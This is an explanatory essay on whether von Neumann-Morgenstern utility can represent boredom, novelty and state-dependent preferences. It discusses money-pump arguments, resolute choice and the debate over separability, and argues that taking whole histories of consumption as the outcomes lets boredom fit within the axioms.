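# Can von Neumann-Morgenstern utility represent boredom, novelty and state-dependent preferences?

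## The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and the problem boredom poses

The von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utility theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how a person's beliefs and desires should affect their choices. Under the theorem, anyone whose preferences among risky prospects meet four conditions chooses as if they had assigned a number to every possible outcome and always picked the prospect with the highest average number. Economists and philosophers call the function that assigns those numbers a utility function. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the theory in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and much later work on rational choice builds on it or criticizes it.

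A common objection to the theorem is based on boredom. A person who has just eaten pasta would rather have curry, but after eating curry would rather have pasta. A function that assigns one number to curry and one to pasta cannot rank each above the other. In *Against utility functions*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant made the same point with fruit: an agent accepts a deal that leaves it with an apple instead of an orange, and in another situation accepts the opposite deal. The participant had earlier asked for a real-life example of a truly circular preference, because nearly every candidate turned out to be a preference for A over B at one time and for B over A at another. The participant did not find the replies very satisfactory. A better reply has to start with what the theorem requires.

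### Lotteries and the four axioms

The theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. For example, a lottery might give a three-in-four chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of a holiday in Amsterdam. An outcome is whatever the theory assigns utility to. A sure outcome also counts as a lottery, in which that outcome has probability 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a choice of holidays to show how lotteries turn a ranking into a measurement. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. The order alone leaves open whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and raising the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent.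 If that happens when the chance is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 3/4 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but once we choose them, the traveller's preferences determine all the other utilities.

In general, if a lottery L yields outcomes O₁ to Oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

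EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

For the traveller's lottery, the sum is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, the same as for Bangkok. The comparison assumes that people rate a lottery at its average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this rule from four axioms, none of which refers to utility.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Two investment portfolios are easy to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder example, two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty, and it is less obvious that anyone must be able to rank these.

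Transitivity requires that if the traveller finds Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, then they also find Cardiff at least as good as Amsterdam.

Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out any outcome so bad that no probability of it, however small, would be worth accepting for a modest gain. Many people, if asked, will refuse any chance of death for $10, however small. But the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a minute chance of death.

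The fourth axiom, independence, says that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. The French economist Maurice Allais found the best-known case against it in the 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is between a gamble that pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and one that pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, with nothing on the remaining tickets in either case. Many people choose the $2,500 gamble. Together these preferences violate independence, because tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options within each choice, and the two choices are otherwise identical. Under the expected-utility formula, preferring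 the certain sum requires 0.34u($2,400) to exceed 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and preferring the $2,500 gamble in the second choice requires the reverse.

### What the theorem proves

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. These preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that the agent ranks every lottery by the expected value of u. This function is unique up to scale and zero point.

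The von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) theorem is a strong result about a few ingredients: a set of outcomes, probabilities and one fixed preference relation. Osborne and Rubinstein, in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, compare a person's preferences to the answers on a questionnaire with one question for every pair of alternatives. The comparison suits the theorem well, provided that the alternatives are lotteries and there is only one questionnaire. The questionnaire doesn't record the date or what the respondent ate the night before, and it involves no trading. If the respondent would answer differently next week, those answers belong to a second questionnaire, and the theorem applies to each separately.

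Real questions, by contrast, come one after another. MacIver, in *Order dependence in preference elicitation*, objects that the usual case for the axioms switches between preferences at a single instant and a sequence of deals during which the person may change their mind. In his example, someone offers him either $100, or $200 if a certain set of a thousand logical formulas can all be true together. Working that out could take too long, so he takes the $100. If the questioner had first shown him a particular solution to check, he would have found that it worked and then chosen the $200 when offered the original choice. He likes money just as much in both cases, but the order of the questions changes what he knows when he chooses.

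Academian's *VNM expected utility theory* (2010), an essay on LessWrong, warns that VNM utility describes decisions and does not measure well-being, so a high number for curry would not mean that curry gives much pleasure. The essay also points out that VNM utility attaches to outcomes, not to items such as curry. The outcome might be a plate of curry, a plate of curry the night after a plate of pasta, or a whole month of dinners, and the axioms don't specify which of these to use. Most people who feel that boredom refutes the theorem have assumed the first option without noticing the others.

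### The diner's three choices

A diner wants pasta after curry, salad after pasta and curry after salad. She eats curry on Monday. For the rest of the week, her local restaurant offers two dishes a night, one of which is always the dish she ate the night before.

| Evening | Eaten the night before | On offer | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | curry | curry or pasta | pasta |
| Wednesday | pasta | pasta or salad | salad |
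| Thursday | salad | salad or curry | curry |

Without the second column, each line is a preference between dishes. She prefers pasta to curry, salad to pasta, and curry to salad. A utility function over the three dishes would need u(salad) > u(pasta), u(pasta) > u(curry) and u(curry) > u(salad). Together these make u(salad) greater than itself, so no such function exists. This failure doesn't depend on lotteries, because a cycle rules out even an ordinal ranking. With only two dishes, the contradiction would be more immediate. Strictly preferring pasta to curry means finding pasta at least as good as curry but not finding curry at least as good as pasta, so a single relation cannot contain both "pasta over curry" and "curry over pasta". Adding the third dish makes the violation a cycle, which is the form that most of the debate about transitivity concerns.

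Few people would find anything wrong with this diner. Suppose any dish is worth 10 to her when she has not just eaten it and 4 when she has. Every line of the table follows from this one unchanging rule.

A second diner could make the same choices for a different reason. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, describes a man called Kurt who prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana, even though he cares only about how the fruit tastes. If Kurt had the same kind of preferences about dinner, he could choose pasta over curry on Tuesday, salad over pasta on Wednesday and curry over salad on Thursday, regardless of what he had eaten the day before. A record of only the dishes on offer and the dish chosen would be the same for both diners.

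Transitivity fails on both sheets, so by the theorem no utility function over the three dishes fits either one. The theorem doesn't explain why transitivity fails. Kurt's tastes are themselves intransitive, which may or may not be a fault, while the bored diner's answers appear intransitive because the waiter copied them from three different evenings onto one sheet. In *Transitivity and the Money Pump*, Block and Barnett (2012) object to the transitivity axiom in general on the grounds that three decisions take place at three points in time, and tastes may have changed in between. This objection fails against the axiom, which concerns preferences that someone holds at the same time, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who infers a violation from a list of purchases alone.

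Baumann is careful about this step. In his main example, Fred goes out to buy a slice of pizza for $2. He decides that spaghetti is well worth $2 more, then that saltimbocca, a veal dish, is well worth another $2, but then that saltimbocca is not worth $4 more than the pizza, because a $4 difference matters to him and a $2 difference doesn't. To call this a cycle, Baumann has to assume that Fred's preferences did not change as he deliberated, and he remarks that there might be independent evidence for this. The sequence of choices can't be that evidence, because someone whose preferences kept changing could make the same choices.

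Real people also make cyclic choices. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky noted that earlier studies had failed to detect significant violations of transitivity, and he designed experiments to elicit consistent patterns of intransitive choice in individuals. A cycle in someone's choices might therefore have either origin.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without referring to states of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes the proposal as highly influential at the time, though economists have largely not followed it, and most philosophers treat a preference as a judgment that explains choices. Samuelson's definition would not settle the case of the two diners anyway, because someone would still have to decide whether to describe the first diner's choice on Tuesday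 as "pasta" or as "pasta on the night after curry".

The same ambiguity arises with relationships. Participants in *Against utility functions* argued over a man who wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he is in one. This seemed like a real contradiction to one participant, because the man would not end up endorsing his past actions and might well take a pill to stop the switching. Another asked how to distinguish him from a man who truly wants relationships now and then, much as people alternate between sleeping and waking.

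### Four complaints in one

The term "boredom" tends to cover several ways a preference can vary, and they do not all raise the same problem for the theorem. In boredom proper, a person's own past consumption changes the value of a thing, which falls with repetition and recovers after a break. Economists have studied the wider class of preferences that depend on experience. Day (1986), in *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, shows that such preferences can generate cyclic or irregular sequences of rational choices once prices adjust, even if the choices would settle into a habit in a fixed environment. He offers this as an explanation of both normal variety and addictive binges, so past consumption can evidently either weaken or strengthen a preference.

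A taste for novelty differs from boredom because it is a preference for what is new. The bored diner is content with a pasta dish she has eaten a hundred times, so long as she did not eat it yesterday. A diner who wants novelty would enjoy pasta on Tuesday and salad on Wednesday if she had never tried them. But if only salad and curry are on offer on Thursday, and she has already tried both, her taste for novelty gives her no reason to pick the curry, and she would prefer a fourth dish.

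Preferences can also depend on outside facts. An umbrella is worth carrying in the rain and a nuisance when it is dry, but boredom doesn't cause that change. The weather could even explain all of the diner's choices, if she likes pasta on mild days, salad on hot days and curry on cold days, and Tuesday was mild, Wednesday hot and Thursday cold.

The last case is a lasting change of values. *Advanced Microeconomic Theory*, a set of graduate lecture slides, gives the example of a person who, on starting to smoke, ranks one cigarette above none and none above heavy smoking. Once the habit has formed, the person ranks heavy smoking first, then one cigarette, then none. Each ranking is transitive, and the contradiction appears only when someone combines comparisons from both. A diner might likewise begin the week ranking salad over pasta and pasta over curry, then permanently come to prefer curry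 on Wednesday night. Her choices up to Thursday match those in the other cases. On Friday, offered curry or pasta, she stays with curry, while the bored diner switches to pasta. A change of values is not always so easy to distinguish from boredom. The economists Stigler and Becker held that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people, which would leave few real changes of taste to explain.

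In everyday English boredom is a state of mind, but "state" also has a technical sense that comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory extends expected utility to cases without given probabilities. In that sense, a state is a full description of the uncertain facts that the agent does not control, such as whether it will rain. The diner's curry on Monday does not fit this definition, because she chose it and knows she ate it. Her hunger or boredom at a given moment is better called her condition. A person's condition can change what they want at the moment without changing their underlying goal. One participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined a robot car whose only goal is to drive as many miles as possible. It needs fuel when its tank is empty but has no use for more just after filling up.

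The other pair is the Dutch book and the money pump. Strictly, a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Someone who pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it does not, has spent £1.20 to get back £1. Their mistake is that their degrees of confidence in the two outcomes add up to more than 1. A money pump exploits preferences instead. It is a series of trades, each of which the agent prefers to make, that leaves the agent worse off by their own standards. Many writers call both Dutch books. MacIver does, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the money pump as "a kind of multi-stage Dutch Book". The difference matters for a bored agent because a bookmaker can sell both rain tickets at once, while a money pump needs a sequence of trades. The diner may eat between the first trade and the last, and her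 preferences may change as a result.

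## The view that circular preferences are irrational

The usual case against circular preferences is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay at least $1 to swap any of these for the one it prefers. It starts with A and $10. A trader offers C in exchange for A and $1, then B in exchange for C and $1, and then A in exchange for B and $1. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with A and $7, though it could have kept A and $10 by refusing to trade.

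Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example of this kind in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells it as a story about a new professor and a corrupt dean. The professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. To the professor, a step up in rank is worth more than $500, but a difference of $1,000 is too much to ignore, so the professor also prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the professor is back on the original contract and $60 poorer, and the dean is offering the assistant professorship again.

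Gustafsson's example of a coffee drinker shows how a person can have circular preferences at a single moment. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, regardless of what she drank earlier.

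Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, shows the problem with circular preferences using a single payment. He imagines preferring onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to swap a slice of mushroom pizza for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom at no charge. He ends up with the same slice he started with and one penny less. He makes all the swaps before taking a bite, so he can't have become bored with any of the slices.

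The argument doesn't depend on meeting traders like this, who are rare. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* quotes the philosopher David Lewis on the similar case of Dutch books. Lewis wrote that anyone a sneaky bookmaker could exploit holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. This is a problem even though such bookmakers are rare and you can always refuse to do business with them. Gustafsson turns this thought into the principle that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation in which they would force you to act irrationally, because being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. He also assumes that it is irrational to knowingly give up money, or anything else you would rather have more of, for something you could have kept for free.

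An agent who prefers A to B might try to avoid exploitation by refusing to pay even the smallest amount to swap B for A. Gustafsson replies that anyone who really prefers A must prefer it by some margin, so they should accept some low enough price. If even the smallest coin is too much, the trader can instead ask the agent to accept a small chance of losing it.

### An agent that sees the trades coming

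So far the agent has treated every offer as if it were the last. If the trader knows which offers are coming and the agent doesn't, the agent may lose only because it was badly informed. Suppose instead that the agent knows all three offers in advance and that a refusal ends the trading. It can then work backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction.

If the agent reached the third offer, it would be holding B and $8, and it would accept and finish with A and $7. Accepting the second offer therefore means finishing with A and $7, while refusing means keeping C and $9. The agent prefers C to A and would also have more money with C, so it would refuse. That makes the first offer a choice between C with $9 and A with $10. The agent pays a dollar for C, which it prefers to A, and makes no further trades, so the pump fails.

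This was a common reply to money pumps until Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that works on agents who think ahead. The trader repeats any offer that the agent refuses, up to three offers in all, and charges only for the swap from B back to A. If the agent refuses the first offer, it will accept the next two and finish with B. If it accepts the first, it will finish with A minus the payment. It prefers that to B, so it accepts all three offers. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the agent trusts itself to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Someone who has just done something foolish has some reason to doubt what they will do next.

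*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removes this weakness with the Upfront Money Pump. The agent again starts with A and $10, but trading ends as soon as it accepts an offer. The table is easiest to read from the bottom up.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It keeps A and pays $1 | It will take B at offer 2 | A and $9 over B and $10 |
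| 2 | It swaps A for B, free | It will take C at offer 3 | B over C |
| 3 | It swaps A for C, free | It keeps A | C over A |

The agent pays a dollar to keep what it already has. It would have ended up with A and $10 if it had refused three times, but it knows that it would accept the third offer, because by then it would rather have C.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that this result doesn't require the agent to trust its own rationality after it has chosen irrationally. If refusing the first offer could be rational, the agent would reach the second still trusting itself to choose rationally. If refusing the second could be rational too, the agent would expect to take C at the third. But it prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer would not be rational, and it would take B there. Since it prefers A and $9 to B and $10, refusing the first offer would not be rational either. The same design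 works for a circle of any length. If a difference of one cent never outweighs any of the preferences, the agent can lose more than a million dollars at the first step of a longer series of offers.

Gustafsson considers another way out, a rule that he attributes to Ahmed. An agent following it avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would not have chosen from all those available at the start. Paying a dollar to keep A is such a result, because the agent could have kept A for free, so it refuses the first offer.

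Gustafsson answers with a money pump that includes a gamble. The agent holds a ticket with an equal chance of winning A, B or C, and would now pay more than $2 to swap any of these prizes for the one it prefers. The trader offers to leave the ticket alone for $1. If the agent refuses, the trader will wait until it learns which prize it has won, then offer that swap for $2. The agent would accept the swap whichever prize it had won. Refusing therefore leaves it with an equal chance of A, B or C and $2 less, so it does better to pay the $1. Ahmed's rule can't prevent this loss, because the agent would have rejected both results at the start in favour of keeping the ticket for free.

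Money pump arguments would prove too much if they also applied to people with ordinary preferences, and an endless series of offers seems to show that they do. Suppose a trader keeps offering you a little more money, but if you never stop accepting, you have to give it all back and pay a fee. Each offer seems worth accepting, but accepting them all leaves you worse off. Gustafsson replies that anyone with foresight who expected to accept every later offer would see that accepting the first one leads to the fee, and would refuse it, so rationality cannot require accepting them all. To show that rationality doesn't even permit it, he needs a more cautious form of backward induction, which rules out an option if rational choices after it could lead to an outcome worse than any that rational choices after the alternative could lead to. Foresight does not, however, protect an agent with circular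 preferences from the Upfront Money Pump.

### Choosing without looking back

These pumps depend on an assumption that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent may face and where each leads. Under separability, whether an option is rational at some point in the tree depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. An agent that holds B and $8, and can swap them for A and $7, should compare only those two combinations. It makes no difference that the agent had A and $10 a few minutes ago.

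Dalcy, in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that the money pump argument describes an agent with no memory. A sensible agent would look at the whole decision tree, rule out every ending in which the trader has pumped it, choose one of the others and stick to that plan. Someone with circular preferences about pizza toppings could recognize the trader's scheme and refuse to trade. They might have to turn down a topping they would like better, but they don't have to consider each choice separately. Dalcy concludes only that the argument against circular preferences makes very unrealistic assumptions, not that such preferences are fine.

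The word "memoryless" slightly overstates what separability requires. An agent that satisfies separability can remember everything, as long as it doesn't treat an option it has already given up as a reason for its choice. The past can still matter by changing what the remaining options are. Gustafsson relies on this in his reply to an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply pick. Once the coin comes down for Abigail, the mother prefers to give the treat to Abigail, so she seems to be taking into account a part of the tree that she can no longer reach. Gustafsson replies that a treat given fairly and a treat given unfairly are different outcomes. By the same reasoning, a bored diner can let Monday's curry affect her choice on Tuesday without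 violating separability, provided that a second night of curry counts as a different outcome from a first.

Dalcy's main point still holds after this correction, because an agent that sticks to its plan does keep its money. Philosophers call this resolute choice. But at the third offer of the Upfront Money Pump, the agent holds A, has planned to keep it, and would rather have C. Gustafsson argues that keeping A anyway is irrational, because the agent acts against its own preference, all things considered. If adopting the plan made the agent stop preferring C, it escaped the pump by giving up its circular preferences, so its escape doesn't defend them. If adopting the plan instead made the agent unable to take C, then it had an extra option at the start, and the argument needs only one possible case in which that option is missing or has too great a drawback.

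The agent might also care more about keeping to its plans, or about not falling for money pumps, than about getting C. This is the most natural thing for a resolute person to say, but Gustafsson thinks this preference is irrational too. He argues that once the agent can no longer get A for free, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost and should not affect what the agent does next. He made the same argument in an online exchange about a related pump, writing that the earlier availability of A "should not concern you" later.

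He accepts that this goes beyond a purely formal theory and restricts what people may rationally care about. Many people hate having let someone cheat them, even when they can do nothing about it, and it isn't obvious that they are mistaken. Rabinowicz took a more moderate position in 2000. He accepted that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but argued that rationality doesn't require anyone to be resolute, because it applies to actions one at a time. A reader who replied to Dalcy rejected separability outright, arguing that agents also choose for their counterparts in other branches of the decision tree.

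Experiments won't settle whether circular preferences are irrational. Gustafsson mentions a 2016 finding that people don't let themselves be money-pumped repeatedly, but doesn't see it as a problem for the money-pump argument, since someone who changes their preferences to avoid a pump seems to have learned the argument's lesson.

Even if Dalcy is right, a firm resolve doesn't give the agent a utility function over A, B and C. If it chooses B and $8 over A and $7 in the middle of a pump, but would make the opposite choice if a stranger offered it the same two options outside a pump, it has no fixed ranking of the two. Resolve may keep an agent with circular preferences from losing money, but the VNM theorem still doesn't apply to those preferences unless the outcomes include more than A, B, C and money.

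In 2013 Gustafsson tried to avoid the dispute by removing the trades. He argued that the fault appears as soon as the professor has to choose among all three contracts at once, because whichever one the professor takes, another is preferable. Levy objects that preferences between pairs don't determine what someone prefers when all three are available. The professor could pick at random, or be content with one of the contracts when choosing from all three, and still have circular preferences between pairs. Levy concludes that the version without trades is no better than the original.

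### Where the money belongs

A different objection concerns what A, B and C stand for. If they include everything the agent cares about, an agent that goes from A back to A has lost nothing, however many times it does so. If the agent also cares about money, A alone isn't a complete outcome. A with $10 and A with $7 are different outcomes, so an agent that moves from the first to the second hasn't gone in a circle. It has ended up with less money, and an agent that could plan would have foreseen this and declined to trade.

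The point about outcomes is correct, but it only counts against a careless statement of the argument. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about, and he treats A and A with less money as different outcomes throughout. The agent's preferences among A, B and C are circular when money is equal, and the agent loses money because the trader charges for the swaps. The argument also assumes that the agent can't undo its losses. An agent that could turn A and $7 back into A and $10 whenever it liked would not be harmed. The point about planning repeats the foresight objection, which the Upfront Money Pump answers for anyone who accepts separability.

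The agent also has trouble planning. In the simple pump, it could stop with A and $10, C and $9, B and $8, or A and $7. It prefers each ending to the one before it, but it also prefers the first to the last, which is the same except for having $3 less. No ending is best, so the agent can't plan for the best one. This may be a more serious problem than losing three dollars. But the argument is close to Gustafsson's about the three contracts, so Levy's objection applies here too. The agent might choose an ending by some method other than comparing the endings in pairs.

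The objection is more helpful to the bored diner. If money belongs in the outcome because the agent cares about it, so does anything else the agent cares about, which might include last night's dinner or the whole week's menu.

### Driving in circles

In a well-known line that Yudkowsky repeats, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro says that if you prefer Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, "you're going to waste a lot of time on taxi rides". *Consistencies as meta-preferences*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, points out that somebody might live in Berkeley, work in San Francisco and like to spend weekends in San Jose. Travelling between the three would then make sense, even though it costs time and money. The essay makes the same point about food, since nobody thinks it inconsistent to want lunch before eating it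 and not afterwards.

The traveller doesn't even need a reason to be in each city. Someone might enjoy driving from San Jose to San Francisco to Berkeley and back to San Jose. That would waste petrol for a driver trying to reach one of the three, but people also take road trips for pleasure.

The reply is that enjoying a circuit is different from having circular preferences. A person who enjoys the circuit buys tickets and uses them. A person with circular preferences about where to be on Saturday would pay a little to swap a ticket to San Jose for one to San Francisco, then swap that for one to Berkeley, and swap that for one to San Jose, all before going anywhere. Similarly, suppose a couple had to pay a cent to get undressed every evening and another cent to get dressed again. They would be two cents poorer, but they would have had an enjoyable evening. The person who trades tickets in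 a circle also loses money, but only ends up with a ticket to the same place as before.

In the simple pump, too, the agent never uses A, B or C between trades, whereas the bored diner ate after every choice.

### Vouchers for a single evening

A fair test for circular preferences should therefore let people trade without consuming anything between trades. It should also fix the date on which they receive their final choice, because wanting curry on Tuesday and pasta on Wednesday isn't a contradiction. Dinner vouchers for a particular evening meet both conditions.

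Suppose the bored diner and Kurt, whose preferences among dinners are circular whatever he ate the day before, both ate curry on Thursday. On Friday morning, each has $10 and a voucher for curry that evening. Until the restaurant opens, each can pay $1 to change the dish on their voucher, as often as they like.

On the scale used earlier, curry is worth 4 to the bored diner for Friday evening, because she has just eaten it, and pasta and salad are worth 10 each. If each point is worth a dollar, she gains $5 by paying $1 to exchange curry for pasta. She won't pay to exchange pasta for salad, which is worth the same, or for curry, which is worth less, so she stops with a pasta voucher and $9. If she had eaten pasta on Thursday instead, she would have kept the curry voucher. Whatever she ate the night before, each dish has a fixed value to her for Friday. She pays for an exchange only if it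 gets her a dish she values more, so a series of paid exchanges can never return her to the voucher she started with.

Kurt exchanges his curry voucher for pasta, then for salad, then for curry, preferring the new dish each time. He now has a curry voucher again, but only $7 left. If the restaurant still hasn't opened, he can make the same trades again. Boredom doesn't justify his preferences, because he hasn't eaten any of the dishes between trades.

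If Kurt thinks ahead, he might stop trading partway through, but the Upfront Money Pump, which also works with vouchers, would still exploit him. The restaurant first offers to let him keep his curry voucher for $1. If he refuses, it will offer a free swap for salad, and if he refuses that, a free swap for pasta. Kurt foresees that he would take pasta at the last offer, so he would take salad at the second, and so he pays the $1 at the first. Given the same offers, the bored diner refuses to pay and gets, for free, one of the dishes she hasn't just eaten.

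Someone who likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays might pay $1 to change shirts every Saturday and another $1 to change back every Monday. This costs them money, but it isn't a money pump, because they get to wear the shirt they want. Suppose instead that on weekdays they prefer yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green, and that they hold a voucher for a red shirt next Monday. They swap the red voucher for a yellow one, then the yellow for a green one, and then pay $1 to swap the green for a red one. They will wear the same shirt that Monday as if they had never traded, but they will have a dollar less.

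The test also works for people who care about the journey. For someone who loves road trips, the vouchers must cover whole Saturdays, with one for the full circuit, one for a day in Berkeley and one for a day at home. If they like the circuit best, they will trade until they have that voucher and then stop. If they prefer the circuit to Berkeley, Berkeley to home, and home to the circuit, the trader can money-pump them.

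All of this assumes that the person's tastes stay the same during the trading. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz explicitly assume this about their pump. The assumption answers Block and Barnett's complaint that tastes may change between decisions, since the diners can make all their exchanges in a few minutes on Friday morning. If Kurt learned something new about the salad halfway through, or lost his appetite, we would have to start again.

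Thursday's dinner also has to stay the same, and the diners have to take account of anything the voucher will change later. A bored diner who eats pasta on Friday will want it less on Saturday. This isn't a problem if she includes that effect in the value of the pasta voucher.

The vouchers must also be worth only what they can buy. Someone who enjoys haggling might keep exchanging them and consider the money well spent. As *Consistencies as meta-preferences* observes, experiments on inconsistent preferences often use money because one pound is as good as another, but a coin collector might prefer one pound coin to another. In each case the person cares about something that the description of the trade leaves out, and we could always add it. If we were free to do that whenever someone's preferences went in a circle, nobody would ever fail the test, so Gustafsson limits the differences that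 people may rationally care about.

Finally, the test can miss circular preferences in someone who keeps to a plan. A resolute Kurt could decide on Friday morning to keep his curry voucher whatever he is offered, and he would then look just like a man whose favourite dish is curry. To detect his circular preferences, the restaurant would have to make him a single offer on a day when he expected no others.

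## The view that boredom belongs in the outcome

The bored diner kept her money in the voucher test because, once she had eaten on Thursday, each dish had a fixed value for her on Friday. The orthodox reply to the boredom objection starts from the same fact. If Thursday's dinner affects how much she wants Friday's curry, then "curry" doesn't fully describe what she gets. The outcome should be the history, the whole sequence of her dinners. A VNM utility function can assign a higher number to a varied history than to one of curry every night, so it can represent her preferences.

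### Two evenings out

Suppose the diner will eat out on Monday and Tuesday evenings at a restaurant that serves only curry and pasta. Curry is normally worth 10 to her and pasta 8, but a dish she ate the evening before is worth half as much. She has eaten neither dish lately. There are four possible histories.

| History | Monday | Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry, then curry | 10 | 5 | 15 |
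| Curry, then pasta | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Pasta, then curry | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Pasta, then pasta | 8 | 4 | 12 |

If she has curry on Monday, her choice on Tuesday is between a history worth 15 and one worth 18, and she takes the pasta. If she has pasta on Monday, her choice is between a history worth 18 and one worth 12, and she takes the curry. These choices are consistent because they are between different pairs of histories, and she ranks the four histories the same way on both days.

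The totals are VNM utilities if she also ranks lotteries by them. For example, she must then be indifferent between curry on both evenings and a coin toss between curry-then-pasta and pasta twice, since the average of 18 and 12 is 15. If she would rather have the two curries for certain, then 15 is too low, and we can find the right number by changing the odds until she is indifferent, as we did for the traveller's utility for Bangkok. Adding up the two evenings is only a convenient way to get the four numbers, and the theorem would apply equally well to four numbers obtained another way.

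Suppose the restaurant offers to toss a coin. In one version of the offer, the toss determines which dish she gets on Monday, and she gets the other on Tuesday. This is an even lottery over the two mixed histories, with an expected utility of 18. In the other version, she gets the same dish on both evenings, and the toss determines which one. This is an even lottery over the two repeated histories, with an expected utility of (15 + 12)/2 = 13.5. She strongly prefers the first version.

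In both versions, she has an even chance of curry or pasta on Monday and the same even chance on Tuesday. The versions differ only in how the two evenings' meals are correlated.

A time-separable utility function can't register that difference. Such a function adds a value for Monday's dish, v₁, to a value for Tuesday's dish, v₂, and neither depends on the other evening. For the mixed histories it gives

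½[v₁(curry) + v₂(pasta)] + ½[v₁(pasta) + v₂(curry)]

and for the repeated histories

½[v₁(curry) + v₂(curry)] + ½[v₁(pasta) + v₂(pasta)]

These are the same four terms in a different order, so a person with time-separable utility must be indifferent between the two versions, whatever numbers we put in. This holds even if she is impatient and cares less about Tuesday, because v₂ can already be as small as we like.

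Therefore, no time-separable utility function can represent the diner's preference, but the preference is consistent with all four VNM axioms. She ranks lotteries by the expected value of the last column of the table, and anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function on the outcomes satisfies the axioms.

### Separability and independence

Boredom violates a condition called consumption independence, which is easy to confuse with the VNM independence axiom because economists call both of them independence. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, define consumption independence as the assumption that what a person consumes in one period has no effect on what they prefer in another. It implies that someone choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should ignore whether they ate Italian food last night or expect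 to eat it tomorrow. Frederick and his coauthors describe the assumption as "analogous to, but fundamentally different from" the independence axiom.

The independence axiom is about things that might have happened instead. Suppose a coin toss gives the diner pasta on tails, and she has to choose between curry and salad for heads. If the coin lands heads, she never eats the pasta, so it can't have bored her and she can reasonably ignore it when choosing. Pasta on Monday is different because she does eat it, and it still affects her appetite on Tuesday.

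The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* splits the same idea into two conditions on preferences between lists, where each place in a list might be one evening's dinner. Preferences are weakly separable if, whenever two lists differ in only one place, the person's preference between them doesn't depend on what is in the other places. They are strongly separable if the same holds for lists that differ in several places. The diner's preferences aren't even weakly separable, since changing Monday's dish reverses her preference about Tuesday's.

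The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that complete and transitive preferences over lists of three or more items can be represented by adding up a value for each item if and only if they are strongly separable. This leaves aside a technical condition for very large sets of lists, and lists of two items need a slightly different condition. A diner who dislikes repetition therefore can't have a utility function for the week that adds up a fixed value for each evening's dish, though her preferences about weeks can still be complete and transitive.

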